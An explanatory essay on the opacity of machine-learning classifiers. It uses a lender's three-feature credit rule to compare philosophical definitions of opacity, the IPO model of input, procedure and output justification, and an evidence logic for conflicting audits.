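# Opaque algorithms and missing justification: explaining and justifying machine learning decisions

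## What makes an algorithm opaque to a person?

An algorithm is a definite procedure that turns an input into an output. A classifier is an algorithm whose output is one label from a fixed set, such as "accept" or "refuse" for a loan application. In machine learning, developers run a program that works out the classifier's rule from past cases, instead of writing the rule by hand. Lenders, hospitals and public authorities use these classifiers to make or guide decisions about people, and often neither those people nor the staff who use the system can check how it reached a given result. Philosophers call such an algorithm *opaque*. It is opaque to a person at a given time if she lacks knowledge of some part of it that matters, or lacks justification for that part. Otherwise it is *transparent* to her.

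Lending is the usual example, and a fair one. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 299 of 300 banks used AI somewhere in their credit and risk decisions. Of the banking leaders who answered, 63% would take a model with little or no transparency over an explainable one if it performed better. (SAS and Microsoft, who carried out the research with FT Longitude, both sell software to banks, and "AI" in the survey covers everything from older predictive models to chatbots.)

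### A lender's classifier

Suppose a lender keeps a record of every past borrower. Each record lists some *features*, the properties the lender uses to describe a case, and a *label*, which is "accept" if the borrower repaid and "refuse" if she did not. These records are the *training data*. The developers choose a general form for the rule but leave some of its numbers, the *parameters*, unset. A training program tries values for the parameters, compares the resulting labels with those in the records, adjusts the values to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The final values are the *learned parameters*, which the classifier uses to label new applicants.

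The classifier in this report's running example uses three yes/no features: steady income (s), a past default (d), meaning a failure to repay a debt, and long residence at one address (r). It accepts an applicant if and only if s and (not d or r). In other words, an applicant needs a steady income and either no past default or a long residence. One applicant has a steady income and a past default, and has not lived long at her address. The classifier rejects her application, and the lender tells her only that it was rejected.

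The program need not contain the rule in that form. Training might instead produce three weights and a threshold, so that the program accepts if 2s − d + r is at least 2, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. This formula gives the same decision as the rule in all eight possible cases.

| s | d | r | 2s − d + r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | accept |
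| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse (the applicant) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

Anyone who has the weights and the threshold can write out this table in a couple of minutes and read the verbal rule off it. But the table soon becomes too long to write out, since thirty yes/no features give more than a billion rows. A neural network, the most common kind of large model, combines many weighted sums. The results of some pass through a non-linear step and into others, so the effect of one weight depends on the values of the rest.

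The people who built such a network are not much better able to understand it. According to Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the values that the parameters end up with. They can usually print those values, but they can't tell from them why a given input leads to a given output. Zednik adds that networks often learn to represent an abstract property of their data in a way that matches no single parameter, in which case knowing each value individually would not explain the network's behaviour.

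Scale is only one reason a person may be unable to see how a classifier works. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives two others: companies and states deliberately keep algorithms secret, and most people lack the training to read an algorithm even when they have access to it. The applicant's problem is secrecy, since her lender's rule fits on one line and she would understand it immediately. Unlike the other two causes, secrecy is something the lender can simply decide to end. It is also easy to misrepresent as a deeper problem. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a 2026 forum post, relays the scholar Alondra Nelson's charge that the AI industry's public talk blurs the difference between what nobody can know about these systems and what companies know but withhold. Her charge is not a measurement, but it is a reason to ask who can't see inside a system, and why,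 whenever someone calls it a black box.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of the later literature starts from a definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Humphreys was writing about simulations, in which a machine carries out so many calculations, so fast, that no person or team could repeat them. He called a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements" (*epistemic* means having to do with knowledge). He thought that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. It can also depend on the agent: one reader may need a certain step of a mathematical proof to be sure of the theorem, while another may find it too trivial to write down. Zednik makes the idea a little more definite by counting an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to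 explain another element or the output.

The definition makes opacity relative to a person X and a time t, so we can't say whether the lender's classifier is opaque without specifying both.

The applicant knows her own income, debts and addresses, but she does not know that the lender looks at these three things or how it combines them. Even if she knew the features, she could learn little about the lender's rule from her refusal, because half of the 256 possible rules for labelling the eight cases would result in a refusal for someone with her values.

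The loan officer types in the three values and reads "refuse" on the screen. To do his job, he needs to know what belongs in each field and what the label means, but he may know nothing about weights. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, surveyed 118 firms in 2024, nearly half of those using AI also reported only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

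The developer knows the weights, the threshold and the training data, but she has never seen the applicant's file and cannot tell whether the default recorded there is the applicant's. She may not work for the lender. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition of the same survey, with 196 firms, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that the firms classed as highly material.

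An auditor can demand both the file and the classifier's weights. When she arrives, she knows less than the applicant does. By the end of the week, the classifier may be transparent to her even though it hasn't changed.

These four people can't be ranked from ignorant to expert, because the developer lacks something that the applicant has. The pattern is older than computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recalls Charles Babbage's account of the mathematical tables that France produced during the Revolution. Rows of human computers each worked one kind of step without seeing the whole, and only the mathematician at the top could survey it. If opacity differs from person to person, it matters whose opacity is at issue. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to whether the decision-maker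 or responsible agent can follow the steps in good time. That version does not cover the applicant, who is the decision subject, the person about whom others decide. Her lack of insight is a separate matter from the lender's.

Humphreys also defined a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. This too is relative to an agent, or at least to a kind of agent. The lender's three-feature rule is not essentially opaque to any adult who can add. A network with a billion parameters may well be essentially opaque to every human, but it need not be to other kinds of knower. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, discusses both kinds of relativity: individuals differ in their knowledge and goals, and they all share limits on how much they can take in. He takes "essential" to mean only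 that the agent has no realistic way past those limits. Zednik reads the term similarly and is hopeful, because if the impossibility comes from limited time, money and computing power, then techniques that use these better will reduce it.

### Knowledge, luck and justification

Both definitions depend on the word "know", and Humphreys did not explain what he meant by it. The traditional analysis equates knowledge with *justified true belief*, which means that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a counterexample that persuaded most philosophers that this is not enough. A similar case could arise in the lender's office. The loan officer believes that the applicant has defaulted before, because a credit file from an agency that rarely makes mistakes lists a default under her name. That default was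 a namesake's, but the applicant did once default on another debt, which no file mentions. The officer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he is right by luck, and few people would call that knowledge.

If opacity is a lack of knowledge, nobody can say exactly when an algorithm is opaque until epistemologists agree on what must be added to justified true belief for it to count as knowledge, and they have not agreed. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, instead define opacity as a lack of epistemic justification for an algorithm's input, procedure or output. The officer has good grounds for believing that the applicant has defaulted but does not *know* it, so that input is opaque to him if opacity is a lack of knowledge, but may not be if it is a lack of justification. Whether this result is welcome depends on how strict one is about good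 grounds, and Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept that the notion of justification needs special care for this reason.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had already moved in that direction, in two steps. They first treat the process itself as a justification, meaning an argument with premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion. In the applicant's case, the premises are her three values, the weights and the threshold. The steps are 2 − 1 = 1, then 1 + 0 = 1, then 1 is less than 2, and the conclusion is "refuse". The epistemically relevant elements are then the steps of this argument.

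Durán and Formanek then replace "does not know" with two more concrete failures. A person may have no *access* to a step, perhaps because the machine produces and discards it too quickly, or because there are more steps than she can hold in memory. Or she may have access but be unable to *survey* the argument. The term comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where a proof is surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in a finite time. How much a person must spell out depends on what she already understands. Somebody who knows how a half-adder works (the small circuit that adds two binary digits) may treat its result as justified without examining its inner workings. Even a machine-code program that prints "hello world" is transparent to somebody who knows the hardware thoroughly, because she can justify each step.

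In the final version of their definition, a process is opaque to X if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Read strictly, this requires both failures, so a network would not be opaque to a developer who can print every parameter but cannot possibly check the resulting computation. That is surely not what they intend. Their discussion treats each failure as sufficient, and so does their version of essential opacity, where it is impossible to have access *and* be able to survey. The charitable reading of "and" in the definition is therefore "or". This matters for machine learning, where developers normally have access to the steps but can't survey them.

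We also need to say what kind of impossibility essential opacity involves. Logical impossibility is far too strict a standard, since a person could check a trillion steps without contradiction. Durán and Formanek use a common-sense reading, on which the limits are those of human beings with finite time, space and mental capacity. By that measure, most scientific computing is essentially opaque to us. They argue, against the sceptic who says we therefore have no right to believe its results, that the reliability of the process can justify belief without anyone having to survey the process.

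### Checking every step and still not seeing why

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that both definitions are too narrow, though he grants that the second improves on the first. Humphreys' definition faces a dilemma over what counts as an element. If a computation is divided coarsely, the elements are clearly relevant, but so few that a scientist may well know them all. If it is divided into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful whether each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek's definition avoids this dilemma because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. Beisbart also sees this as the weakness of their account, since everybody in the field already knew that simulations cannot be verified by hand, and this is only one of the ways in which a simulation is opaque.

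Beisbart's counterexample is a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a huge computation and has checked each step. Yet she may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step before, without grasping that three of those earlier values are the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if something had been different. Susan lacks understanding, but the computation is transparent to her under both earlier definitions. Beisbart therefore proposes a definition on which a method is more opaque the harder it is for human beings to learn why it gives the results it gives, and to understand the reason once they have it.

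The first half of Susan's problem is as severe for a classifier as for a climate model, but the second half is milder. The developer can change r from no to yes, rerun the program and get "accept" within a second. She then knows what would have happened, although in a large network she may still not understand why.

Beisbart's definition, unlike the others, allows for degrees of opacity. This is an advantage, because a decision tree with fifty branches and a network with a billion weights should not count as equally opaque. But the definition measures difficulty for humans in general, so it does not capture the differences between applicant, officer, developer and auditor. Beisbart wants a general measure because, if relevance depended on what an agent happened to care about, a process would absurdly stop being opaque to anyone who lost interest in it. Relevance can depend on a person's role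 instead, as it does when Zednik asks what each party must know to play its part. A process can then still be opaque to an indifferent loan officer. For decisions about individual people, it seems better to define opacity relative to agents, while keeping Beisbart's warning that checking is different from understanding.

### What the applicant may be asking for

When the applicant asks why the lender turned her down, she may be asking any of several questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

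She may want a *causal explanation* of what produced this result. The classifier rejected her because of her past default together with her short residence, and would have accepted her if either had been different. Zednik observes that one can explain the same computation by the physics of the hardware, by the mathematics, or by something closer to reasons, and that all of these are legitimate but not equally useful to a given person. For example, a readout of the processor's voltages would not help her.

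The applicant may want *epistemic justification*, grounds for believing that the output is correct. The explanation does not provide this, because it shows only that "refuse" follows from the rule and her data, and the same could be shown for a silly rule. Beisbart similarly argues that checking a simulation's computation justifies its result only if the starting values and the model's assumptions are right. For the applicant, "correct" has to mean more than that the output follows from the rule. The lender refuses her because it believes people like her are too likely not to repay, and the evidence for that is the repayment record of earlier borrowers with the same three values. The refusal itself will never provide any evidence, since someone who gets no loan has no chance to repay it. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* treats the whole epistemology of algorithms as a question about this sort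 of justification.

Or she may want a *moral justification*, a reason why it is acceptable to treat her this way. Suppose the lender has excellent records, and 30 of every 100 past borrowers with her values failed to repay. Her risk is then well established, but so is the fact that if the lender refuses everyone like her, 70 of every 100 people it turns away would have repaid. The statistics don't settle whether the lender may do that, or whether it may hold a short residence against someone who moved to look after a sick parent. Conversely, a lender might use a rule that nobody could object to as unfair, but have no evidence that it predicts repayment.

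Philosophical definitions of opacity mostly concern the first two of these wants. Public argument about algorithms often begins with the third, and much of it depends on three other terms. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of it. *Trust* is expecting the system, or the people behind it, to do what one needs, firmly enough to accept the risk of disappointment. *Accountability* means that others can require someone to answer for a decision and put it right.

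A loan officer who must follow a classifier's output relies on it even if he does not trust it. The applicant bears the consequences even without trusting the classifier or relying on it. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the Financial Conduct Authority's position that firms remain responsible for a complex system's effects on their customers even if they cannot explain the system in technical detail.

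## Which parts of an algorithm does a person need justification for?

Kubyshkina and Petrolo take their three components (input, procedure and output) from a standard textbook's description of an algorithm as a well-defined procedure. They define an algorithm as opaque to a person at a given time if the person lacks epistemic justification for at least one of the three at that time. They call this the IPO model.

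Replacing knowledge with justification keeps Gettier's puzzle out of the definition. It also allows an algorithm to be transparent to someone who is wrong about it, because justification doesn't require truth, as knowledge does. Suppose a credit agency that rarely makes mistakes lists a default under the name of someone who has never missed a payment. The loan officer has good grounds for entering "yes" under past defaults, but his belief is false. This input would be opaque to him under a definition that required knowledge, but it isn't under Kubyshkina and Petrolo's. They seem content with that, since they say elsewhere in the paper that an agent may know an algorithm's data even if the data are incorrect.

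The phrase "justification for an input" is also a little odd, because people have justification for believing statements, and an input is often just a number or a picture. The three requirements make more sense as three beliefs: that these values went in, that this is how the algorithm gets from them to a label, and that the label is correct. Only the last belief concerns whether the result is right, beyond what happened.

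### Why one gap is enough

Kubyshkina and Petrolo hold that the components are independent, "at least in principle", and conclude that a gap in any one of them is enough for opacity. *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023), a later paper, makes the more cautious claim that the components are related but none reduces to another.

The lender's rule shows this. Somebody who knows the rule and the label "refuse" can't work out the input, because five of the eight possible inputs lead to that label. Somebody who knows one applicant's values and her label can't work out the rule. But somebody who knows both the values and the rule can work out the label. Justification for the output is a separate requirement only because it concerns whether "refuse" is correct, which takes evidence about repayment. If it meant only grounds for believing that the classifier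 printed "refuse", anyone with justification for the input and the rule would already have it.

The gaps' independence shows that they are different, but not that each should be called opacity. A better reason to call each one opacity is that it can hide a mistake that the other components won't reveal. A person can understand the rule perfectly without noticing that the file belongs to somebody else, and checking the file won't show them that the rule is silly.

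### The face-recognition example

Kubyshkina and Petrolo illustrate the definition with a convolutional neural network, a type of network that programmers use to recognise faces. Its *hidden layers* lie between the input and output layers, and some of them perform convolutions. In a convolution, the program slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sums show where a pattern such as an edge occurs. Suppose a user gives the network two photographs to find out whether they show the same person.

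Someone who uses a neural network to check whether two photographs show the same person may not know which images the developers used to train it. This is input opacity, and it concerns the relation between her photographs and the training images. If the developers used hardly any pictures of old people, for instance, she has little reason to expect a good result for two pictures of her grandmother. She may also not understand the hidden layers, perhaps because she has never learned what a convolution is. This is procedure opacity. Finally, the network may report two different people when she knows that both photographs show the same one, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo call output opacity. They add that the three occur together in most real systems.

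The example of procedure opacity makes the opacity seem too easy to remove. A person can quickly learn what a convolution is and still not know why this network failed to match these two faces. In the example of output opacity, the user has a belief that contradicts the output, but the definition requires only that a person lack justification for it. Someone who compares photographs of two strangers has no such belief, yet she may also have no grounds for accepting the output. Decisions about people are usually like this. A loan officer, for example, doesn't know in advance who will repay.

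For the lender's classifier, the answers for three of the people involved are as follows.

| | Input: which values went in? | Procedure: how do they lead to a label? | Output: is "refuse" correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | No. She knows her own circumstances, but not what the lender entered. | No. The lender keeps its rule secret. | No. She has no figures on how similar borrowers repaid. |
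| Loan officer | Yes, if he has good reason to rely on the credit file. | No. He sees only the label. | At best, if the lender has shown him how past labels compared with repayments. |
| Developer | No. She has never seen the applicant's file. | Yes. She can work through the formula. | Only conditionally. She knows how people with these values repaid, but not that the applicant has them. |

The classifier is opaque to all three, but they need different things. The developer could fill both of his or her gaps by looking at the file. The applicant has three gaps, and publishing the rule would fill only one of them.

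### Two meanings of "input"

In the table, the input is the three values the officer typed in, but in the face-recognition example it was the training images. The 2022 paper uses "input" in both senses, since its formal part takes inputs to be the data someone inserts into the algorithm. In 2023, Petrolo and colleagues use the word only for the cases to be classified, and treat the training data as part of the procedure, along with the trained model.

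Who has justification for the input depends on what "input" means. If it means the training data, the developer has justification for it and the officer does not. If it means the case at hand, the reverse is true. The first reading leaves out the applicant's file. If a namesake's default were recorded there by mistake, the error would fall under no component except perhaps the output, even though a wrong file is one of the simplest ways for a decision to go wrong. The second reading includes the file but puts too much into the procedure, which now has to cover both the rule and the training data. An auditor who understands the rule but doesn't know whose repayment records it came from would lack part of the justification for the procedure. So would someone who has all the records but can't follow the rule.

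A tidier solution is to apply the IPO definition to each algorithm in a machine learning system separately. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that there are at least two, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. The training program's input is the past records, its procedure is to adjust the parameters repeatedly, and its output is a classifier. The classifier's input is an applicant's three values, its procedure is the learned rule, and its output is a label. The training program's output is thus the classifier's procedure, which may be why the two sets of questions are easy to confuse.

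### What other classifications add

Petrolo and colleagues leave open whether their definition covers every form of opacity, and they list several classifications they still want to compare it with.

Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy and the mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning. The components of the IPO model are instead the places where a person's justification may be missing. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, praises Burrell for separating causes that the debate had often conflated, and its writer admits to having conflated them too. The IPO model covers all of Burrell's cases but doesn't distinguish between their causes. For example, an applicant who isn't allowed to see a one-line rule and a developer who faces a billion weights both lack justification for the procedure. The applicant needs only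 a letter from the lender, while the developer may need a technique that nobody has invented. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the best strategy for making a system transparent varies, so it is worth recording the cause of a gap in justification as well as its place.

Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency they may have. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

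A single "yes" in the table's procedure column can mislead, because functional and structural transparency both concern the procedure. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Those cosmologists could have known exactly what the software was supposed to calculate and still have been wrong about what the code did. With neural networks the problem is usually the reverse, because a developer can follow the code from neuron to neuron without learning the general rule by which the network sorts its cases.

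Run transparency is harder to place in the IPO model. Creel's example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Suppose the same thing happens at the lender's office. The officer enters a steady income, no past default and a short residence, which should lead to "accept", but a flipped bit turns "no default" into "default" and the classifier refuses. Neither the officer, who knows what he typed, nor the developer, who knows the rule, can detect the fault from that knowledge. The IPO model covers this case only if "procedure" means what the machine actually did, but the textbook description of an algorithm suggests that it means the rule.

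Another of Creel's examples is the risk scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these scores rely on the number of earlier arrests, and police are more likely to arrest people of some races than others for the same crime. A defendant may know that the court has his arrest count right, so the classifier's input is correct. To find the fault, he would have to know how the data were produced, which is mostly a question about the training program's input.

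Boge's two dimensions apply to deep neural networks. *How-opacity* concerns how training changes the function the network computes, and *what-opacity* concerns what the network has learned. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, draws a similar distinction. With *training opacity*, experts can't say how the parameters resulted from the training data (presenting the same data in a different order can change the final model considerably). With *inference opacity*, they can't say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input. If we apply the IPO definition only to the finished classifier, what-opacity and inference opacity fall under "procedure", but how-opacity and training opacity have no separate place. They fall under the training program's procedure if we count that program as an algorithm too.

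*Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine, 2022) gives the broadest of these classifications, distinguishing access, semantic and link opacity. *Access opacity* is a limited ability to locate the parts of the training data, training program or learned model and say what role they play. The IPO components cover this well. *Semantic opacity* means that a person can't attach any meaning to what the system stores or the steps it performs. For example, a weight in a deep network is just the number that made the prediction error small. Kubyshkina and Petrolo can include this under the procedure if having justification for a procedure requires understanding it and not just checking it.

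They miss *link opacity*, which occurs when users learn too little from a system about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the thing it predicts. Facchini and Termine imagine a molecular biologist who wants to understand how certain mutations lead to a disease. To her, a decision tree and a deep network are equally opaque, although she could follow every branch of the tree. The lender's rule has the same defect. Long residence may go with repayment because people with secure jobs tend to stay put, or because settling down makes people more careful with money. A developer could have justification for the input, the procedure and the output without knowing which explanation is true. She doesn't need to know this to predict repayment, but a lender would need to know it to help people become better borrowers.

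### When the algorithm changes

A person's grounds can change over time, and so can the algorithm, because developers often retrain a classifier when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where experts can't say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same findings for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't simply trust the newer diagnosis, because additional training data sometimes make a model less accurate.

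Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 2 to 3, so that only applicants with a steady income, no default *and* a long residence get a loan. An officer who learned the old rule and hasn't been told about the change still has good grounds for believing that the old rule applies, unless he knows that the lender often updates its system. Only a surprising refusal will eventually undermine those grounds. The procedure is therefore transparent to him on the IPO model, although he is wrong about it. It is opaque on Humphreys' definition, because he no longer knows the rule. The IPO model seems to concede too much to the officer's good faith, and this is the clearest case in which a definition that doesn't require beliefs to be true gives the worse answer.

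A person who understands both versions may still not understand the difference between them. The IPO model applies to one algorithm at a time, while update opacity concerns the relation between two. That relation is obvious for the lender's threshold but not for two large networks, and explaining only the current network won't reveal it. Developers can at least limit unexpected changes. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version labels 80 of 100 cases correctly and the new one 90, but the new one gets only 72 of the original 80 right, the score is 0.9. The new version is more accurate overall, but it makes eight new mistakes on cases where users had learned to rely on the system.

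Human experts may also change their advice without notice, but Hatherley argues that they can answer questions about the change, and that a single system may affect millions of decisions at once.

### When the user is the one who is wrong

The face-recognition example has the awkward implication that a network can be opaque to a user because of her own mistake. Suppose she is sure that the photographs show different people, and the network correctly reports that they show the same person. The output then "does not fit with her current set of beliefs", in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's words, so the network is opaque to her. Conversely, a loan officer who expects everyone from a certain street to default will see no conflict with their beliefs when the classifier wrongly refuses one of them a loan.

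The best reply is that the definition requires justification, and that agreement with a person's existing beliefs is a poor substitute for it. If the user's certainty comes from a glance at a blurred picture, it may not outweigh what she knows about the network's accuracy. In that case she has justification for the output, even if she refuses to believe it. If she has good grounds for her mistake, perhaps because a passport office has told her that these are two people, she lacks justification for accepting the output. It is then right to call the network opaque to her, as long as nobody takes this as a criticism of the network. The officer's prejudice gives him no justification for accepting or rejecting the output.

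This reply leaves a related problem. In an example from the 2023 paper, a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a dog by checking the head, nose and whiskers. If it labels a cat as a dog, Petrolo and colleagues count it as opaque to a user who knows the animal is a cat. But she may see exactly what went wrong, for instance that the classifier gave too much weight to the shape of the head. Most people would call such a classifier wrong, not opaque. The IPO model implies that it is opaque, because she can't have justification for accepting an output she knows is false. Defenders of the model should probably admit that they are using the word in a technical sense.

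### Almost everything is opaque to almost everyone

Kubyshkina and Petrolo acknowledge that most algorithms people deal with every day are opaque to them. But if a spelling checker and a cancer-detection network are both opaque to nearly everyone, calling them opaque doesn't help us decide which to worry about. Greif and Beisbart both speak of degrees of opacity, but the IPO definition doesn't allow for them.

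It does provide a basis for them. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, seven of which count as opaque, and some of the seven are better than others. An auditor who has the weights and the repayment records, but not the file, is better off than an applicant who has none of the three. But the seven don't form a single ranking, even by the number of gaps, because one gap may matter more than two others.

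Justification for a single component also comes in degrees. Records of 50,000 past borrowers support the output better than records of 50 do, so every "yes" in the table depends on a decision about how much evidence is enough. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that such decisions depend partly on the consequences of being wrong. A bad spelling suggestion wastes a second, so weak justification is enough. Kubyshkina and Petrolo could accept this without changing their three components, but then calling an algorithm "opaque" would convey very little without specifying to whom, in which component and by what standard.

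### The missing purpose

The definition leaves out what a system is for. Sullivan discusses a project that shows why this might matter. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home to recover. A neural network was the most accurate. A more readable model trained on the same data gave patients with asthma a very low risk of death. The data supported this only because hospitals had put asthma patients straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing, and did not put the network into use.

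A doctor who uses the readable model knows what she entered about her patient and can follow the rule, and the output "low risk" is correct for patients whom a hospital treats. All three components seem justified, yet sending the patient home would be dangerous. The definition can account for this because the purpose determines what the output means. If the doctor uses the label to choose whom to send home, "low risk" has to mean low risk *at home*, and she has no justification for believing that. The purpose therefore doesn't need to be a separate component, but anyone who applies the definition has to state the purpose before judging the output.

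Some differences of purpose remain despite this reply. Sullivan compares a risk score that judges use in parole decisions with an imaginary one that doctors use to offer extra cancer screening. Both scores take account of a person's postcode. A doctor may reasonably tell a patient that people in her area fall ill more often, but a prisoner told that people from his area reoffend more often can rightly answer that what matters is what *he* would do. The two predictions could be equally well supported, so the difference is in their moral justification, which is outside the scope of an account of epistemic opacity.

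A purpose can also make one of the components look unnecessary. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people who want transparency for the sake of fairness, trustworthiness or the chance to contest a decision should instead want an algorithm that helps them understand why its decision is correct. If so, someone could have all she needs without any justification for the procedure, yet the algorithm would still count as opaque to her under the IPO model. That seems too strict for a doctor choosing a treatment, but less so for the refused applicant. A lender could give her excellent reasons why "refuse" is correct even if its program had rejected her on different grounds, and she can't contest those grounds unless she knows what they were.

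## How can a logic state that a justification is missing?

Epistemic logic studies statements about what someone knows or believes. It adds symbols called *operators* to ordinary logic, so that if p is a statement, Bp means that a certain agent believes p. Kubyshkina and Petrolo use it to restate their definition of opacity. Stating the definition exactly lets them check whether a person can really lack justification for one component of an algorithm while having it for the other two. It also requires them to decide what "justification" means in each case, which the informal definition leaves open.

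They adapt a logic that van Benthem and Pacuit (2011) proposed in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* and that van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit developed further in *Evidence Logic*. Standard logics of belief represent the possibilities an agent still takes seriously, but not how she arrived at them. This one also represents her separate pieces of evidence, so it can describe someone whose sources disagree.

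### Worlds, evidence sets and scenarios

A *possible world* is one complete way things might be, as far as the agent can tell. Let p be the claim that the lender's classifier predicts repayment well, and suppose an auditor only wants to know whether p is true. Then two worlds are enough, one where p is true (w) and one where p is false (v). One of them is the actual world, but she doesn't know which. W is the set of all the worlds, here {w, v}.

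A piece of evidence is a set of worlds that, according to the evidence, contains the actual world. A report that the classifier predicts well is the set {w}. Smaller sets are more informative, and W is uninformative because it rules nothing out.

Evidence can be false, since an evidence set need not contain the actual world. The agent's sources may contradict each other, and she need not know which of them are reliable. Van Benthem and colleagues impose only two constraints on her collection of evidence sets. No evidence set is empty, so a single piece of evidence may be wrong but never contradicts itself. W is always one of the sets, so the agent knows the range of possibilities.

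To form beliefs from conflicting evidence, the agent groups her evidence sets into scenarios. A collection of sets is consistent if any finite number of them have at least one world in common. A *scenario* is a consistent collection that would become inconsistent if she added any of her other evidence sets.

The three operators have the following truth conditions, where φ stands for any statement:

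- □φ, "the agent has evidence for φ", is true if φ is true in every world of at least one evidence set.
- Bφ, "the agent believes φ", is true if, for each scenario, φ is true in every world that all the sets in that scenario have in common.
- Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true if φ is true in every world in W.

(Van Benthem and his co-authors write A instead of K and introduce it as a technical convenience, but they suggest reading it as knowledge.)

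### Two audits that disagree

Now suppose the auditor reads two earlier audits of the lender. One concludes that the classifier predicts repayment well, and the other that it doesn't. Her evidence sets are {w}, {v} and W.

She has evidence for p, because p is true throughout {w}, and evidence for ¬p ("not p"), because p is false throughout {v}. These two sets have no world in common, so they can't be in the same scenario. One scenario therefore consists of {w} and W, whose only common world is w, and the other consists of {v} and W, whose only common world is v. To believe either claim, she would need it to be true in both w and v, but p is false in v and ¬p is false in w. So she believes neither, which seems right for someone with two equally good reports that contradict each other.

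But suppose eight more audits support the classifier. The logic still gives the same result, because all nine favourable reports are the same set {w}, and a collection of sets contains each set only once. In general, if there are finitely many worlds, one piece of evidence for φ stops the agent from believing ¬φ, because that piece belongs to some scenario, and φ is true in all the worlds shared by that scenario's sets. A careless audit therefore blocks a belief as effectively as a good one. Van Benthem and colleagues mention that one could also model the sources and the agent's trust in them, but they don't do so.

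### Evidence that adds up

Pieces of evidence can also support a belief jointly. Suppose the lender has used three versions of its classifier, and the auditor wants to know which one rejected the applicant. There are three worlds, 1, 2 and 3, one for each version. The date of the decision rules out version 2, so one evidence set is {1, 3}. The layout of the rejection letter rules out version 1, so another evidence set is {2, 3}. The third is W, which is always an evidence set.

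Let q be the claim that version 3 made the decision. All three evidence sets contain world 3, so they form a single scenario, and 3 is the only world they have in common. The auditor therefore believes q. But she has no single piece of evidence for q, which is what □ requires, because each of her sets also contains a world where q is false. Van Benthem and Pacuit use a model with this structure to show that removing all the evidence for a claim need not remove the belief.

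This example also shows why □φ and □ψ together don't imply □(φ ∧ ψ), where ∧ means "and". The auditor has evidence for "version 1 or 3" and evidence for "version 2 or 3". Together the two claims amount to q, but she has no evidence for q, because □ requires one set that supports the whole claim. In the more extreme case of the two audits, she has evidence for p and evidence for ¬p, but can't have evidence for "p and not p", since only an empty set could support that. Van Benthem and Pacuit say that an agent "must do work" to combine her evidence. One kind of work they represent is *evidence addition*, in which she accepts a further set as evidence. Once the auditor has drawn her conclusion and added {3} to her collection, □q is true.

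So a person can have evidence for a claim without believing it, as with the audits, or believe a claim that no single piece of evidence supports on its own, as with the versions. Knowledge implies both evidence and belief. If φ is true in every world in W, then □φ is true, because W is an evidence set. Bφ is also true, because the worlds that a scenario's sets have in common all belong to W. The reverse doesn't hold. The auditor believes q but doesn't know it, because worlds 1 and 2 are still in W.

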